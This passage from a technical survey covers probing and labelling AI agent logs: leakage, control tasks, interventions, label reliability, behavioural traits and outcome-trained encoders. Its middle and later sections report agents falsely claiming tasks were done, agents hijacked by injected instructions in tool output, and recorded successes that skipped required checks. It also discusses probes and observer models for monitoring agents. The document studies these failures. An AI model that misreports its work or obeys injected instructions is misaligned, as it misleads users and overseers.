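Here w is the share of success–failure pairs in which both runs come from the same task. In the example w is 0.18, but it was below 0.001 in the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured. When w is that small, pooled AUROC almost entirely measures how well the predictor separates easy tasks from hard ones. On the SWE-agent logs, scoring each run by how often the same model had failed the same task in its other runs gave a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

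They also probed the hidden states of two language models working as coding agents during the first ten turns. Within a task, the probes' average AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. Probes on the same hidden states could identify the code repository almost perfectly. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same pattern in language models solving maths problems. Four tokens into the reasoning, a probe for whether the answer would be correct had an AUROC of 0.849 when attempts at all problems were pooled, but only 0.496 among attempts at the same problem.

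Leakage can also inflate a probe's score. If runs of the same task appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can recognise the task and predict its usual outcome. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) started with a classifier that predicted failure from the size of a run, then added features describing which steps depended on which earlier ones. On SWE-agent logs, these features raised the AUROC by 0.085 when runs were split at random, but lowered it by 0.011 when all runs of a task were kept on the same side of the split.

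Leakage can also lower a score. The data in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) came in pairs of near-identical examples with opposite labels. Splitting the pairs between training and test sets gave an accuracy of 24%, far below chance, because each test example closely resembled a training example with the opposite label. Keeping each pair in the same set gave 56%.

Even the point at which researchers cut a log can leak information. One published failure predictor read the first 25% of each run, but that cut depends on the run's final length, so it reveals information available only after the run has ended. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt this predictor and got an AUROC of 0.63 with that cut, against 0.57 with a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run.

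Testing a probe on tasks that were not in its training data prevents it from relying on memorised tasks, but it may still recognise from the wording that a new task is hard. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues separated tasks in this way, and their scores were still higher when they pooled runs across tasks than when they compared runs of the same task. A convincing test of outcome prediction therefore requires both holding out whole tasks and comparing runs of the same task.

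The best reply is that outcomes are an especially hard case. Each run has a single outcome, which depends heavily on the task. A disc's colour or an agent's current subgoal changes during a run, so recognising the task reveals much less about it. The log also becomes more informative about the outcome as a run proceeds. Among SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC of a classifier given the log rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten.

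### Did the model learn to encode it?

A probe has its own weights, so it may have learned the property itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the *control task* in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They probed ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

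They called the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was the most accurate by a small margin, but it could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its accuracy is only weak evidence of what ELMo represents.

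Selectivity is useful for detecting probes that memorise, but a high value doesn't rule out that the probe is reading another property that correlates with the intended one. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), therefore goes too far in giving the usual interpretation, that high selectivity indicates the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the control task is unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so memorising is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on control labels comes only from the probe, because the vectors contain the identity of each word, which the control task requires.

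The right control for an action log depends on which shortcut is likely. The simplest control is to shuffle all the labels. Any probe should then score at chance on unseen runs, and if it doesn't, there is a leak or a bug. But shuffling all the labels also breaks their link to any shortcut, so it can't show whether the original probe relied on one.

A better control shuffles the labels so that only the shortcut can still predict them. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work in an intervention. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.28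 in one model and 0.26 in the other. An equivalent control for agent logs would shuffle outcomes among runs of the same task. The control probe could still learn how hard each task is, so only the real probe's improvement over it would count as evidence of information about the run.

#### Random features

Control tasks address what the probe might have learned, but *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) raises a problem with the vectors themselves. Some weighted sum of enough random nonlinear functions of an input will approximate almost any smooth property of that input. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so with a wide enough vector it can succeed even if the network has learned nothing.

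They demonstrated this in a simulation with two properties, the coordinates of a point in a square. They passed each point through 256 fixed random cosine waves and fed the result to a small neural network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover the coordinates almost perfectly from the network's output, even though the network's weights were random.

To distinguish this case from one in which the properties dominate the representation, they propose three diagnostics. *Reverse predictivity* turns the probe around and predicts the vector from the properties:

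R²(reverse) = 1 − E‖f − f̂(z)‖² / E‖f − f̄‖²

Here f is the vector, z the known properties, f̂(z) the best linear prediction of the vector from them, f̄ the average vector and E the average over examples. Reverse predictivity is the share of the vectors' variance that the properties explain. If one coordinate holds the property and 99 others vary just as much for unrelated reasons, a probe recovers the property perfectly, but reverse predictivity is only 0.01. Because r properties can explain at most the variance along r directions, reverse predictivity should be compared with its maximum possible value, which is the share of variance along the r directions in which the vectors vary most.

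*Spectral concentration* measures whether the properties lie along those main directions. It rescales the top r directions to equal variance, so that each counts equally, and averages the fraction of each direction's variance that the properties explain. *Transfer to new conditions* means training a probe in one setting and testing it in another. In the simulation, the probe was trained on points near the centre of the square and tested on locating points further out.

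These are the scores for networks 1,024 units wide:

| Network | Ordinary linear probe | Reverse predictivity | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with a penalty on large weights | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trained, no penalty | 1.000 | 0.786 | close to 1 | 0.996 |
| Random weights | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.713 | 0.892 |

The ordinary probe can't distinguish the three networks, but reverse predictivity separates them clearly. The other two diagnostics work better on narrower networks. At a width of 64, for example, the random network's spectral concentration was only 0.31.

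Kutluozen and colleagues then tested pretrained vision models. For instance, they gave DINOv3 cartoon scenes in which they knew every object's position. Linear probes explained 88% of the variance in the positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the vectors, compared with 2% for an untrained copy. When they trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on another, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. All their pretrained models were vision models, so applying the diagnostics to action logs is an inference. However, the mathematics doesn't depend on the type of input, and they suggest the Othello board probes as a candidate for the same diagnostics.

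A low score doesn't show that a property is missing or unimportant. A model reading a coding agent's log has to represent files, tools, error messages and much else, so any one property will account for little of the variance, but it could still determine the next action. The comparison with an untrained network answers part of the objection, because linear probes did poorly on untrained Othello-GPT, so random features are unlikely to explain the 99% accuracy on the trained model. This is good evidence that training made the board readable, but it doesn't show that the board dominates the hidden state.

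### Does the model use it?

In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example of information that a model encodes but mostly doesn't act on. They probed small language models for whether a request needed a tool, such as a search engine. The probe's AUROC was above 0.99, compared with about 0.50 when the labels were shuffled. Yet in over 80% of the cases where the probe detected the need for a tool, the model didn't call one.

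Interventions are stronger evidence than decoding because they change the vector while the input stays the same. If long runs usually fail, a probe for failure may be detecting run length, and more data of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. Changing the vector at least shows whether the direction affects the output. When Wang and colleagues added their tool direction to the hidden state of one model, the probability of starting a tool call rose by about 5.5 percentage points, while a random direction of the same size lowered it by 0.2 points. So the tool direction influences the model, although usually not enough to produce a call.

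Interventions can mislead too. A common one deletes the probe's direction and checks whether the model gets worse. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows the flaw with a vector that stores the same property twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first coordinate, deleting its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read the property from the second coordinate, as the model may be able to.

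Jiang used probes to find and delete directions encoding a property in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones. Deleting one direction reduced performance on this task and a similar one by at most 4.9%, but this does not show that the models hardly used the property, because new probes could still read it. He then kept deleting directions, fitting a new probe each time, until the probes fell to chance or he had removed 100 directions. This eliminated between 78% and 98% of performance above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced performance by at most 4%. Repeated deletion removes only what a linear probe can read, so a model might still recover the property nonlinearly.

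An edit can also change the output by a route that the model never normally uses. Suppose a model's state has two coordinates. The first stores a property as 1 or −1, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do respond to the second, which is always 0 in normal runs, so an edit that makes it nonzero can change the output. Copying the state of a run with (1, 0) into a run with (−1, 0) leaves the output the same, because only the first coordinate changes.

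If we copy only the part of the difference that lies along the diagonal, we add (1, 1) instead of the full difference (2, 0), and the edited vector is (0, 1). The second coordinate is now nonzero, so the output changes as if the model had been using the property all along. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls such a route to the output a "dormant parallel pathway".

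In this example, copying part of the state has a larger effect than copying all of it, which is a warning sign. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. They often found this with distributed alignment search, a popular method that learns which part of a state to copy. On one benchmark, its median score was two to three times that of copying the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the method to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding it for larger effects. A large effect from a learned edit is therefore weak evidence until someone has compared it with the effect of copying the whole state.

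The Othello edits withstand these objections fairly well. An accidental pathway could easily raise one score, but it seems unlikely to produce the correct set of legal moves repeatedly.

With an observer model, even a perfect intervention shows only what the observer uses, not how the agent chose its actions.

### Will it work on new tasks and agents?

"Held-out data" can mean new runs, new tasks or new agents. *AgentDrift* (2026) is a benchmark of logs from agents that malicious instructions may have hijacked. Its test set has 1,881 trajectories, but every task template in them also occurs in the training set, so a good score shows that a detector works on new runs of familiar tasks.

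A probe's accuracy may fall only modestly on unfamiliar material. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), a probe estimated how creative a language model's answers about everyday objects were. Its accuracy fell by about 5 to 6 percentage points when the training data left out the object being tested, such as a bowl. But the relationship between a feature and an outcome can also reverse on new data. Zhao held out each of six collections of agent logs in turn and trained on the other five. On two of the six, the size of a run predicted failure worse than chance.

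Logs from new agents are a harder test of a probe, and an important one for observer models. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) used Qwen3-8B to read logs that other models had produced, and probed its hidden states for whether the agent had encountered malicious instructions in a tool's output. This could allow a small open model to monitor agents whose own hidden states are inaccessible. Larger training sets narrowed the gap between training and held-out performance, so probes trained on few logs had probably relied on quirks of those logs.

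Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, applied most of these tests to a single probe. They probed the acting model itself, π0.5, a robot controller that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The probe predicted task progress, defined as the fraction of the run remaining, and explained 95% of the variance on whole runs held out from training. Even powerful nonlinear probes performed much better with the real labels than with shuffled ones.

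In a further test, the instruction changed from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" while the images stayed the same. A robot reaching for the pear is making no progress towards moving the apple, but the probe's output hardly changed. The probe had apparently been estimating progress from the images alone, which neither the held-out runs nor the shuffled labels had revealed.

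They trained another probe on data that included swapped instructions, labelled as no progress. This probe responded to the instruction but explained only 33% of the variance in ordinary runs. In a separate test, the robot ignored a swapped instruction in all ten episodes and reached for the original fruit. The first probe may therefore have tracked the robot's actions fairly well but its instructions poorly.

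Adding a progress direction to the hidden state didn't steer the robot. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions didn't become more like those from later in the run. The test used only one direction, at one layer and one strength, so a different edit might still work.

The original kind of probe was nevertheless useful on new tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues built an alarm that goes off when predicted progress falls behind schedule, for instance because the camera image has become blurred. They calibrated it on three of six tasks and tested it on the other three, repeating this for every possible split. Its average AUROC for flagging whole episodes was 0.91 on the calibration tasks and 0.85 on the new ones. The alarm requires the normal duration of each task, so someone has to time a few successful runs, or make a good estimate, before using it on a new task.

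## Behavioural labels and how to compare vectors with them

No set of rules determines whether a coding agent was careful, got stuck or succeeded, the way the rules of Othello determine what is on every tile. To test whether a vector represents such a property, researchers need a *behavioural label*, a description of what the agent did that doesn't come from the vectors. Labels can come from a test of the finished work, a fixed rule applied to the log, a person who reads the log, or a language model that reads it. Each source introduces its own kinds of mistakes, and a probe trained on the labels can learn them.

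### Test results

Most benchmarks check a run automatically when it ends. For a coding agent, the check is usually a set of hidden tests, all of which must pass. The resulting label of success or failure describes the state the agent left behind, and either label can be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), which audits simulated robot tasks, calls a success that the robot didn't earn a "phantom success". For instance, the robot may only be passing through the accepted position when the benchmark ends the episode and records a success. In a "silent failure", the robot carries out the instruction in a way that the checker doesn't accept.

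Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured both errors in SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks. Two language models looked for tests that required something the task description left out, and a test counted only if it rejected an alternative fix that followed the description. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had such a test. One test relied on a private method that the description never named, so an agent could pass only by guessing the name. Two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing the verdicts, and both agreed with 33 of 45 suspected faults in the tests, so 55% may be somewhat too high. Of 1,854 patches that passed their tests, 26.1% were wrong because they broke something that had worked before.

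These errors correlate with failure. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved in eight attempts had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Adding one sentence to the description of one task raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight. A probe trained to predict failure on such runs would partly learn to recognise badly described tasks.

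Automatic checks on web tasks can be too strict as well. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), they passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. One check rejected a run because its answer didn't exactly match "Acadia National Park".

### Fixed rules

A rule computes the label directly from the log. For example, *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a rule that flags every attempt to write to an app that the agent wasn't given, including attempts the app refused. A rule always gives the same log the same label, and researchers can relabel old runs whenever they improve the rule.

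Rules are less dependable when the label depends on the meaning of free text. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that claim to have completed a task when the database shows they haven't. His rule searched the last message of each of 1,730 failed runs for claims of success, such as "all set", and for admissions of failure, such as "I cannot". It labelled 616 runs as false successes and 753 as honest failures. The other 361 were ambiguous because they contained both kinds of phrase or neither. Human labels matched the rule's in 91.5% of 200 sampled runs, but the sample excluded the ambiguous ones.

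Comparing vectors with such labels can be circular. If the rule uses the closing message and the vector encodes the same message, a probe may only recover the rule. To check for this, Advani trained detectors to tell false successes from real ones, using either the closing message alone (AUROC 0.934) or the rest of the log (0.924). The rest of the log was therefore nearly as informative as the closing message. These figures come from a random split of the runs; on tasks absent from the training data, the AUROC was 0.83. To take the same precaution with learned vectors, researchers should withhold from the observer model the part of the log that the rule uses.

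### People

People can label behaviour that is hard to capture in a rule, such as misunderstanding an error message. Researchers usually measure the reliability of these labels with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two coders for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each coder marks 10 of 100 steps as planning, and they agree on 90 steps. The agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Both coders marked only five of the 15 steps that at least one of them marked.

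Annotators can disagree on even the simplest question, whether a run succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students judged this from recordings of agents using phones, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time.

Labelling by hand is also slow. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs of coding agents with more than 63,000 steps, so a language model first drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed each failed run separately. Their agreement (κ) ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label. Since both reviewers started from the same draft, some of this agreement may come from the draft. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing annotators' labels with labels that a reviewer assigned before seeing the annotators' labels.

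### Language models

A language model can label a million steps, but its accuracy depends heavily on the question it is asked. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), three people checked thousands of a model's labels for the type of action in each step. Agreement between the model and the people (κ) ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 on one benchmark and from 0.76 to 0.97 on another.

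Judging success from the log is much harder. Advani tested whether five language models could separate false successes from real ones, using several prompts. None reached an AUROC above 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages, which false successes also contain. For every judge in *AgentRewardBench*, at least 30% of the runs it marked as successful had failed according to the experts. The judges in both papers date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

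Agreement between models is weaker evidence that labels are correct than agreement with people. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for labelling agent logs, reports that two models agreed on 91% of labels (κ = 0.82). But two models can make the same mistake, for instance when the same confidently worded message leads both to mislabel a log.

### How label errors affect AUROC

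AUROC compares every positive case with every negative one. Suppose a probe gives three successful runs scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failed runs 0.6 and 0.2. The successful run has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so a probe whose probabilities are all far too high can still have a perfect AUROC.

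Wrong labels limit the AUROC that a probe can reach. If the two classes are equally common and a share ε of the labels in each is flipped at random, then

A(measured) = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(A(true) − 0.5)

If 10% of the labels are flipped, even a perfect probe would score only 0.90, so a score of 0.85 may be close to the best possible.

Systematic errors in the labels can make a probe look better than it is. If a test accepts only patches that use a certain private name, a probe can predict the label by detecting that name, even if the vectors represent nothing about the quality of the fix.

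### A vocabulary for what agents do

Labels are comparable across studies only if researchers use the same categories. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, propose a taxonomy called Act·ONOMY for this purpose. They built it from 565 sentences describing agents' behaviour, which they selected from 20 published papers. They took their initial categories from an existing framework for language agents. A language model then suggested a category for each sentence, and six of the researchers reviewed the suggestions, adding, renaming and merging categories. The taxonomy has 10 groups of actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories.

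| Group | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Grounding | Exchanges information with users, environments, tools or other agents |
| Retrieval | Looks up information in documents, databases or on the web |
| Reasoning | Analyses or combines information it already has |
| Planning | Works out what to do next |
| Evaluating | Judges whether a result is correct or good enough |
| Deciding | Commits to one option |
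| Executing | Carries out an action or ends the run |
| Reflecting | Examines its own earlier work |
| Learning | Updates its knowledge in a way that lasts beyond the run |
| Memory | Stores, updates or deletes notes |

The sub-actions make finer distinctions. For example, evaluating has one sub-action for checking a result against a known answer and another for judging a result without one.

In one run, the coding agent SWE-agent noted that it should test its changes, then that it couldn't run the necessary server, and submitted the changes anyway. Act·ONOMY turns this into a short sequence of labels that researchers can search for in other logs. Gao and colleagues found the pattern in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones, too few runs to show that it is linked to failure.

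They also measured how consistently people and models apply the categories. The table shows κ at each level, with a version of κ for three coders in the last column.

| Level | Two people, 20 sentences from papers | Two people, 90 quotes from logs | A person and a model, 36 quotes | Three models, 523 quotes from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.76 |
| Sub-action | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.71 |
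| Finest category | – | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.65 |

The ten groups are reasonably reliable, but people largely disagree about the finest categories when they read real logs. At that level, the models agree with each other far more than people do, but they agree with a person no more often than another person would. The models may be applying the categories by shared conventions that people don't use. Their agreement is also somewhat inflated because it covers only quotes that all three models had picked out.

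Another weakness of the taxonomy, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that it comes from researchers' descriptions of their agents. These descriptions may emphasise what the agents are designed to do and leave out small habits that appear only in the logs.

### From labelled steps to traits

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used Act·ONOMY to look for lasting differences between models. They call their method A-B-D, for Agent Behavioral-Data. They selected 27,803 of 345,667 public trajectories, covering 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 types of task. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled all 947,383 steps. It picked out up to three short quotes in each step and assigned each quote to a group and a sub-action.

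They used the labels to compute 211 features for each trajectory. Some measure how often an action occurs and at what stage of the run, and others measure which actions occur together or follow one another. One, for example, is the probability that a step with planning comes right after a step with evaluation. They also removed code and file paths from the agent's text and used a standard word-counting program to compute 107 features of its language, such as the share of words that are pronouns.

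A model may seem to plan a lot only because its harness tells it to. To separate these influences, Zhao and colleagues fitted the following equation for each feature:

feature = average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

They subtracted the estimated task and harness effects, then kept only the features that passed three tests:

1. **Stability.** They split each model's runs on a type of task into two random halves and correlated the halves' averages across models and tasks. Since half the runs give a less precise average than all of them, they corrected the correlation r to 2r/(1 + r), which had to be at least 0.7.
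2. **Consistency across tasks.** Models that score high on one type of task should also score high on others. The average correlation between types of task had to be at least 0.3, roughly the upper end of what psychologists find for people across situations.
3. **Differences between models.** At least 10% of the remaining variance had to lie between models, as opposed to between runs of the same model.

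Of the 318 features, 179 passed the stability test, 118 of those were also consistent across tasks, and 79 passed all three tests. Zhao and colleagues then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that explain why features vary together. They found two factors in the action features and four in the language features.

| Factor | What raises the score | High-scoring models | Low-scoring models |
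|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Stating a plan at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o3 |
| Deliberate | Analysing each observation before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | Writing in full sentences | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models, MiniMax M2.1 |
| Responsible | "We", "you", "please", "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 models |
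| Energetic | Remarks such as "let me check" and "great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 |
| Absolutist | "Not", "never", "all", "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most others are near the average |

The features measure less than their names imply. "Responsible", for instance, mostly measures polite and inclusive wording, so a model could score high on it while acting recklessly.

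To test whether the factors depend on a particular type of task, Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out one type each time. The two action factors were almost unchanged every time, but the absolutist factor changed considerably without the software engineering tasks and disappeared without the dialogue tasks.

Step labelling is the weakest part of the method. When a person labelled 56 steps independently, κ between that person and GPT-OSS-120B was only 0.30. GPT-OSS-120B labelled planning in 22 steps, while the person labelled it in 11. The person labelled memory actions in 13 steps, and the model labelled none. Agreement with people was much higher for the models that Gao and colleagues tested, but those models were more capable. The tasks also differed, because here the person and the model each had to choose which passages to label.

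Random errors mostly average out over each model's roughly 350 trajectories, but systematic errors don't. If GPT-OSS-120B treats phrases like "now I'll" as planning, a model that often writes this way will look planful on every kind of task, and the feature will pass all three tests. The planful factor could therefore partly measure writing style.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the factors with the models' answers to a Big Five personality questionnaire, and found almost no relationship. Energetic behaviour and self-reported extraversion had a correlation of 0.07. Among pairs that should match, the strongest correlation was between responsible behaviour and self-reported agreeableness, with a size of 0.20 but in the wrong direction. In people, self-reported traits correlate with matching behaviour at about 0.30. Zhao and colleagues conclude that one can learn little about how a model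 acts from how it describes itself. That is plausible, but the correlations would also be weak if the factors measured the traits poorly. For example, counting words like "great" may not measure extraversion.

### Using the features as a yardstick

People defined each of A-B-D's 318 features, so each feature's meaning is known in advance, although the labels can contain errors. A-B-D doesn't learn any vectors, but its features can help researchers interpret learned vectors, whose coordinates have no such definitions. For example, researchers can train a probe to predict the share of planning in a run from its trajectory embedding, then test the probe on new tasks. They can also check whether runs with similar embeddings have similar features, and use the labels to examine clusters found without them.

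A trajectory embedding should be compared with the features of the same run, and an agent vector with feature averages over many runs. A feature can pass the A-B-D tests even if 90% of its remaining variance lies between runs of the same model, in which case the model's average is a poor predictor of any single run.

Unreliable labels again limit how well predictions from the vectors can correlate with them. In the usual model of measurement error, even a perfect prediction of the true value has a correlation with the noisy label of at most the square root of the label's reliability, or about 0.84 for a reliability of 0.7. A low correlation could therefore mean that the vectors lack the property or that the labels are too noisy to show it. If the agents change, a label such as "planning" may also come to cover different behaviour.

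### Training a representation on outcomes

Researchers can also use labels to train the encoder that produces the vectors. Precog-RM, an encoder by Gill and colleagues, turns a run into a trajectory embedding z of 128 numbers and is trained on one label per run, success or failure. For each task, it uses two *prototypes* as reference points: c(pass), the average embedding of a few successful runs, and c(fail), the average embedding of a few failed ones.

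The closer a new run is to the pass prototype, the more probable success becomes:

p(pass) = exp(−d(z, c(pass))) / [exp(−d(z, c(pass))) + exp(−d(z, c(fail)))]

where d is the ordinary straight-line distance. For a small example, suppose the embeddings have only two numbers. Two successful runs are at (1, 1) and (3, 1), so the pass prototype is (2, 1). Two failed runs are at (5, 4) and (7, 4), so the fail prototype is (6, 4). A new run at (2, 4) is 3 away from the pass prototype and 4 away from the fail prototype, which gives

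p(pass) = e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73

With squared distances of 9 and 16, the same run would get a probability of 0.999. Earlier methods of this kind used squared distances. Gill and colleagues found that plain distances worked better when the training runs came from several agents, with an AUROC of 0.877 on the function-calling benchmark, compared with 0.843 for squared distances.

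Training follows the same procedure. In each of 10,000 rounds, the program picks one task, forms the prototypes from four successful and four failed runs, and classifies eight other runs. It then adjusts the encoder to make the true outcomes more probable. The encoder learns to separate successful runs from failed ones on many tasks, so it needs no further training on a new task.

The table shows the AUROC on new tasks, with prototypes formed from about 33 labelled runs per task. The numbers in brackets are for the best simple classifier fitted to the same runs.

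| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (Tau2-Bench) | 0.950 (0.928) | 0.930 (0.917) | 0.925 (0.919) |
| Function calling (BFCLv3) | 0.876 (0.857) | 0.923 (0.926) | 0.873 (0.948) |
| Simulated clinic (AgentClinic) | 0.777 (0.773) | 0.865 (0.849) | 0.781 (0.772) |

With this many labelled runs, Precog-RM usually has only a small advantage. It helps more when labels are scarce. With two successful and two failed runs per task, it matched or beat the best simple classifier given eight of each.

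#### Precautions against leakage

Gill and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each task and averaged the results. The classifier therefore couldn't score higher by recognising which tasks are hard, a shortcut that inflates many other scores. They also held out a third of the tasks from training.

For the clinic, Gill and colleagues removed the last step, which contains the graded diagnosis, and also filtered the cases. Agents could often make the diagnosis from general medical knowledge without ordering any tests, so the researchers reran each case without the option of ordering tests and evaluated only those in which this clearly reduced the success rate. This left 26 of 150 cases for GPT-5-mini. The clinic results therefore apply only to cases where the agent's investigation was likely to matter.

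The customer-service runs still included their final messages. Advani found that closing messages on the same benchmark help to distinguish false successes from real ones, so Precog-RM may partly rely on them. But they can't be its only source of information, because a version that classifies unfinished runs was confident enough to stop 45% of the customer-service runs early, and 84% of those predictions were correct.

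#### New agents and new benchmarks

Precog-RM transfers fairly well to agents that were not in its training data, though it still needs labelled runs from the new agent to make its prototypes. Gill and colleagues used only four successful and four failed runs. Encoders trained on one agent's runs had an average AUROC of 0.795 on the other agents. Training on two agents raised this to 0.835 on the third, close to the score of about 0.86 for agents in the training data. All the encoders were trained on the same tasks within a benchmark, so the improvement came from the variety of agents.

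Transfer to new benchmarks failed:

| Tested on | Trained on this benchmark | Trained on the other two | Untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.923 | 0.816 | 0.829 |
| Function calling | 0.879 | 0.763 | 0.807 |
| Simulated clinic | 0.793 | 0.623 | 0.678 |

The untrained encoder has an advantage here because random weights preserve much of the information in the original text vectors. Training on other benchmarks seems to overwrite some of this information with distinctions that don't help on the new benchmark. Training one encoder on all three benchmarks worked almost as well as training a separate encoder for each, so one encoder can cover several domains if it is trained on all of them.

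### Success is not the same as method

Precog-RM predicts success well, but its training doesn't require the vectors to represent how the agent worked. If one coding agent finds a bug by careful testing and another by a lucky guess, both runs count as successes, and training pulls their vectors towards the same prototype.

*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) illustrates the general problem with two negotiators who get the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Advani cites a similar problem with agents, from an audit of a customer-service benchmark in which between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes violated procedure, for example by skipping a required check. Training an encoder on outcomes treats these runs as examples to imitate.

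The same behaviour can also lead to different outcomes. Gill and colleagues restarted clinic runs from just before the diagnosis and had the same agent make the diagnosis ten times. For the three agents in the main experiments, between 17% and 34% of the runs produced a real mixture of correct and incorrect answers. Because of this randomness, even a perfect description of the investigation could predict success with an AUROC of at most 0.89 to 0.95.

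For some purposes, only the outcome matters. Gill and colleagues used Precog-RM to stop runs early while training another model, which cut computation by up to 47% with a modest loss in performance. But someone who wants to know whether an agent cheats or checks its work needs more than an accurate prediction of success.

A direct test would hold the outcome constant. Researchers could take only the successful runs of one agent on one task, have people label the method used in each, and train a probe to predict the method from the vectors. They could then train a second probe on the original text vectors, which were made without outcome labels. If the probe works on the text vectors but fails on Precog-RM's, training on outcomes has made information about the method harder to recover. Gill and colleagues evaluated Precog-RM only on outcomes, so it is still unknown whether a probe could predict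 the method from its vectors.

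## Clusters of behaviour found without labels

Probes and labels can only test for properties that someone has thought of in advance. In clustering, an algorithm first groups vectors that lie close together, and people then look for what the members of each group have in common. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that does this for logs with millions of steps. It clusters text embeddings of the steps, then has a language model name each cluster from a small sample of its members. This takes little compute because the language model never reads most of the steps. But Dar warns that steps may contain long blocks of code, which affect the vectors but carry little information about the agent's behaviour.

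### K-means

K-means divides vectors into K groups, where K is a number the researcher chooses:

1. Pick K starting centres, for example K of the vectors at random.
2. Assign each vector to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes group.

Suppose five runs contain 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11 edits, K is 2, and the starting centres are 1 and 2. In the first round, only the run with one edit belongs to the first centre. The other four average 6.5, so the second centre moves there. The runs with 2 and 3 edits are now closer to the first centre, so they switch groups. The centres move to 2 and 10.5, and after that nothing changes.

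No round can increase the *inertia*, the sum of squared distances from each vector to its centre:

J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²

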